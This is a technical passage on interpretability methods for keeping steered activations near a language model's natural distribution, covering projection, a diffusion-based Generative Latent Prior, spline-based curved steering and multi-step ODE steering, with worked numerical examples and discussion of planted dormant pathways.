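Researchers can correct an activation after editing it, which avoids retraining. The simplest method projects the edited activation onto a flat approximation of the natural activations nearest to it, as in Grant and colleagues' Algorithm 1, then runs the later layers on the result.

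Projecting an edited activation onto neighbours from the intended class can itself add the information that the edit was meant to add. Suppose the second coordinate of an activation is 1 for all plural sentences and −1 for all singular ones. If we project an unedited plural activation at (3, 1) onto its singular neighbours, the second coordinate becomes −1, and the network will probably output "is". Success after projection is therefore weak evidence that the edited direction carries this information, unless projecting the unedited activation fails to produce the same answer.

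The projection can also erase a signal that the network uses. PCA keeps the directions with the most variation, whether or not they affect the output. Suppose that, among singular sentences, an irrelevant feature has a variance of 4 and the verb's tense has a variance of 0.04. The irrelevant feature accounts for 99% of the total variance, so a 95% threshold would keep only that feature and replace every sentence's tense with the average. If an edit stops working after projection, it may have depended on divergence, or the projection may have removed a small but real signal.

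The researcher must choose the number of neighbours and directions, and assume that the natural region is nearly flat over that neighbourhood. The projection also doesn't remove overshoot along the directions it keeps, and this overshoot could be enough to activate half of Liu and Chen's planted units. Projecting onto the convex hull of the natural activations limits the overshoot, but the researcher must then assume that weighted averages of natural activations are acceptable.

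Grant and colleagues suggest such projections as possible safeguards, but demonstrate one only in the four-number circuit. Liu and Chen use a related projection in later layers as part of a detector, so their results don't show whether correcting the edited site would prevent an edit from using a planted pathway.

### Learning the distribution with a diffusion model

A more flexible approach is to learn the shape of the natural distribution from a large sample of activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* by training a diffusion model they call the Generative Latent Prior (GLP).

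The GLPs learn from one billion residual-stream activations, collected by running Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on web text. Each GLP covers the middle layer of one Llama model and treats every token's activation separately. The GLPs for the smaller Llama have 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, so the largest is more than twice the size of the Llama model itself.

Training mixes a natural activation z₀ with random noise n:

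z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tn

At t = 0, z(t) is the original activation z₀, and at t = 1 it is pure noise n. Given z(t) and t, the GLP learns to predict n − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from noise and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction. This form of diffusion is called flow matching.

To correct an edited activation, the GLP starts partway instead:

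1. Apply the steering edit.
2. Rescale each coordinate using the natural mean and standard deviation.
3. Mix the result half and half with noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise in 20 steps with the GLP.
5. Undo the rescaling and run the later layers.

The noise hides details of the edited activation, and the GLP fills them in with values typical of natural activations. More noise allows a larger correction but loses more information.

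Suppose one rescaled coordinate is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, equally often and independently of all other coordinates, and steering has pushed it to 3. Mixing it with standard Gaussian noise n at t = 0.5 gives 1.5 + 0.5n. A perfect denoiser returns 1 whenever this value is positive, which happens in 99.9% of cases, so it removes the overshoot and keeps the plural meaning. But if steering had set the coordinate to its natural value of 1, the mixture would be 0.5 + 0.5n, and the denoiser would return −1 in about 16% of cases. At t = 0.25, this error rate would fall to about 0.1%.

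Many coordinates of a real activation carry related information, so the denoiser can often recover what the noise hides. The example suggests that the correction works best on exaggerated edits and may erase a small edit that was already natural. Luo, Feng and colleagues likewise find it most helpful when the steering vector is at least as long as the average activation.

### How natural the generated activations are

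Luo, Feng and colleagues compared samples of 50,000 activations using the Fréchet distance, which depends on the means and covariances of the two samples. The GLP generated its activations from pure noise in 1,000 steps.

| Compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Another real sample | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations generated by the largest GLP | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

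The SAE has the easier task here because it starts from real activations. Even so, the GLP's distance for the 8-billion-parameter model is closer to the SAE's than to that of another real sample. In plots along the two main directions of variation, generated activations are nearly indistinguishable from real ones, but differences may remain along the other 4,094. The Fréchet distance can also miss differences in shape, such as that between a ring and a filled cloud with the same mean and covariance.

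Another test applies the correction to unedited activations, with the same noise level and number of steps as in steering. This increased the 8-billion-parameter model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstruction. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. The GLP removes less of the information that later layers use than the SAE does, but it still removes some, so researchers should also measure the effect of the correction without the edit.

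### Better steering, but no test of the mechanism

In the steering experiments, a language model scored the generated text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the intended concept. Both scores are needed because a correction that cancelled the steering would also make the text fluent. Luo, Feng and colleagues therefore varied the steering strength and compared the best combinations of the two scores.

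The GLP improved this trade-off in two settings on the 8-billion-parameter models, one with 500 random SAE latents and the other with steering vectors for three personality traits. In the second setting, the GLP was trained on the base model and applied to the instruction-tuned model, so the learned distribution transferred reasonably well.

For persona steering, the paper's printed examples compare outputs with a fluency score of only 34 out of 100. At that fluency, the GLP allowed a steering strength of 3 instead of 2, but both texts are partly incoherent, so better scores at equal fluency do not necessarily mean good text.

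In a third experiment, they steered the smaller model towards positive sentiment with mean-difference vectors. GLPs trained with more compute gave better results, in line with their lower training loss. The gap between that loss and its estimated minimum of 0.52 halved with every 60-fold increase in compute.

These results make it more likely that leaving the natural distribution causes some of the damage from strong steering. Xu and colleagues inferred such damage only from outputs. Here, a correction based on natural activations restored fluency without a matching loss of the concept. Luo, Feng and colleagues also take the SAE result as evidence that some latents steer badly because their directions lead off-manifold, not only because their descriptions are wrong.

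The experiments did not test for hidden pathways. The steering direction might activate a dormant unit both before and after correction, and the concept and fluency scores would not detect it. "Natural" here means typical of web text, which is much broader than the natural distribution for most interpretability tasks. A unit that is always inactive on agreement prompts might be active on other web text, so the GLP would not necessarily remove a state that activates it.

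A GLP that models each token separately can also miss inconsistencies between tokens. In the first example of activation patching, a vector computed from "key" appears beside later vectors that still reflect "keys". Each vector may be natural on its own, so the GLP would have nothing to correct. Luo, Feng and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together. They also suggest conditioning the GLP on the original activation to reduce information loss.

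### Following a curve instead of a straight line

Some regions of natural activations are so curved that adding a vector to move from one natural activation to another passes outside the region along the way. For example, on a ring of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line between two points 90° apart is 0.29 inside the ring.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a similar shape in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. When they varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100, the average activations traced a smooth curve.

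To change the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500, the researchers first added half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. The predicted mean moved as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. They then fitted a *spline*, a smooth curve through given points, to the average activations for the intermediate means. Moving along the spline changed the mean while keeping the standard deviation much closer to 100.

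Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes, each trained to recognise a particular mean. Steering along the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 again produced predictions with the wrong spread. Interpolating smoothly between neighbouring probes worked better, but only between about 300 and 500. The probes could identify the mean with up to 99% accuracy, so a direction that works well for reading a variable isn't necessarily good for changing it.

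The spline method assumes that the variable is continuous and that the researcher has natural examples along its range. If those include examples with a mean of 500, whole-state patching could produce that prediction without a spline, so the curve is more useful for values between the examples. Replacing an activation with a point on the curve erases the ways it differs from the average. Adding the difference between two points on the curve to the activation preserves this variation, but assumes that it is still natural at the new location.

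Keeping an edit close to natural activations is harder when it changes two variables. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one curve for the mean and one for the standard deviation, but could not reconstruct the surface for both variables by adding the two curves. An edit that moves along one curve and then the other might therefore leave the natural region, even if either movement alone would stay within it.

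Checking the entire predicted distribution is stricter than checking a single answer, since linear steering gave the right mean but the wrong spread. However, the spline comparison used activations from the last layer, which is followed only by normalisation and the unembedding. There were no later attention heads or MLP units to act as hidden pathways, so we can't tell from this experiment whether curved steering would avoid hidden pathways. The method has also been tested only on numerical tasks.

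### Many small steps

Another way to follow a curve is to recompute the direction after each small step. The path then follows a differential equation

dh/dt = v(h)

where v(h) is the direction to move from the current activation. Standard steering takes a single large step in a fixed direction. Sarfati and colleagues cite ODESteer, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues, which uses gradients to guide the path between two contrasting clusters of activations.

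On the ring, suppose v(h) always points along the tangent and we want to move about a quarter of the way round. A single step of the required length ends 0.86 outside the ring. Nine smaller steps end 0.14 outside, and 90 end 0.014 outside.

The smaller steps help only because the tangent is the right direction. If v(h) came from a classifier that separates singular from plural activations, it would point towards stronger evidence for the plural. That direction might lead out of the natural region, and smaller steps would only follow it more accurately. The GLP learns its directions from natural activations, so following them accurately should at least end near the learned distribution, though this doesn't determine which mechanism the later layers will use.

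### Why the closest successful edit may be the wrong one

Moving an edit closer to natural activations can make it work through a dormant mechanism instead of the natural one. In the earlier example, an edit at distance m from natural activations succeeds above m = 4 on its own and above m = 3.25 with a planted dormant pathway. Reducing m from 5 to 3.5 therefore turns an edit that succeeds with or without the pathway into one that depends on it.

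Now suppose a researcher reduces the distance as far as possible while preserving the answer. The edit ends just above m = 3.25, much closer to natural activations, but it now succeeds only because of the pathway. Liu and Chen's results for site distance fit this pattern.

The CL loss could have this problem if it pulls the edit back only far enough to keep the right output. A downstream penalty is better suited to preventing it, because using the pathway then raises the loss. But this works only if the penalty detects the pathway's activity as unnatural and outweighs the benefit of the shortcut.

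Average distances can also hide the edits that matter. If a method brings 990 of 1,000 edits very close to natural activations and moves the other ten slightly further away, the EMD will probably fall, but those ten may be the only edits that activate a dormant unit. To find out, researchers would have to examine the later computation for individual edits, or repeat Liu and Chen's test with pathways planted in the model.
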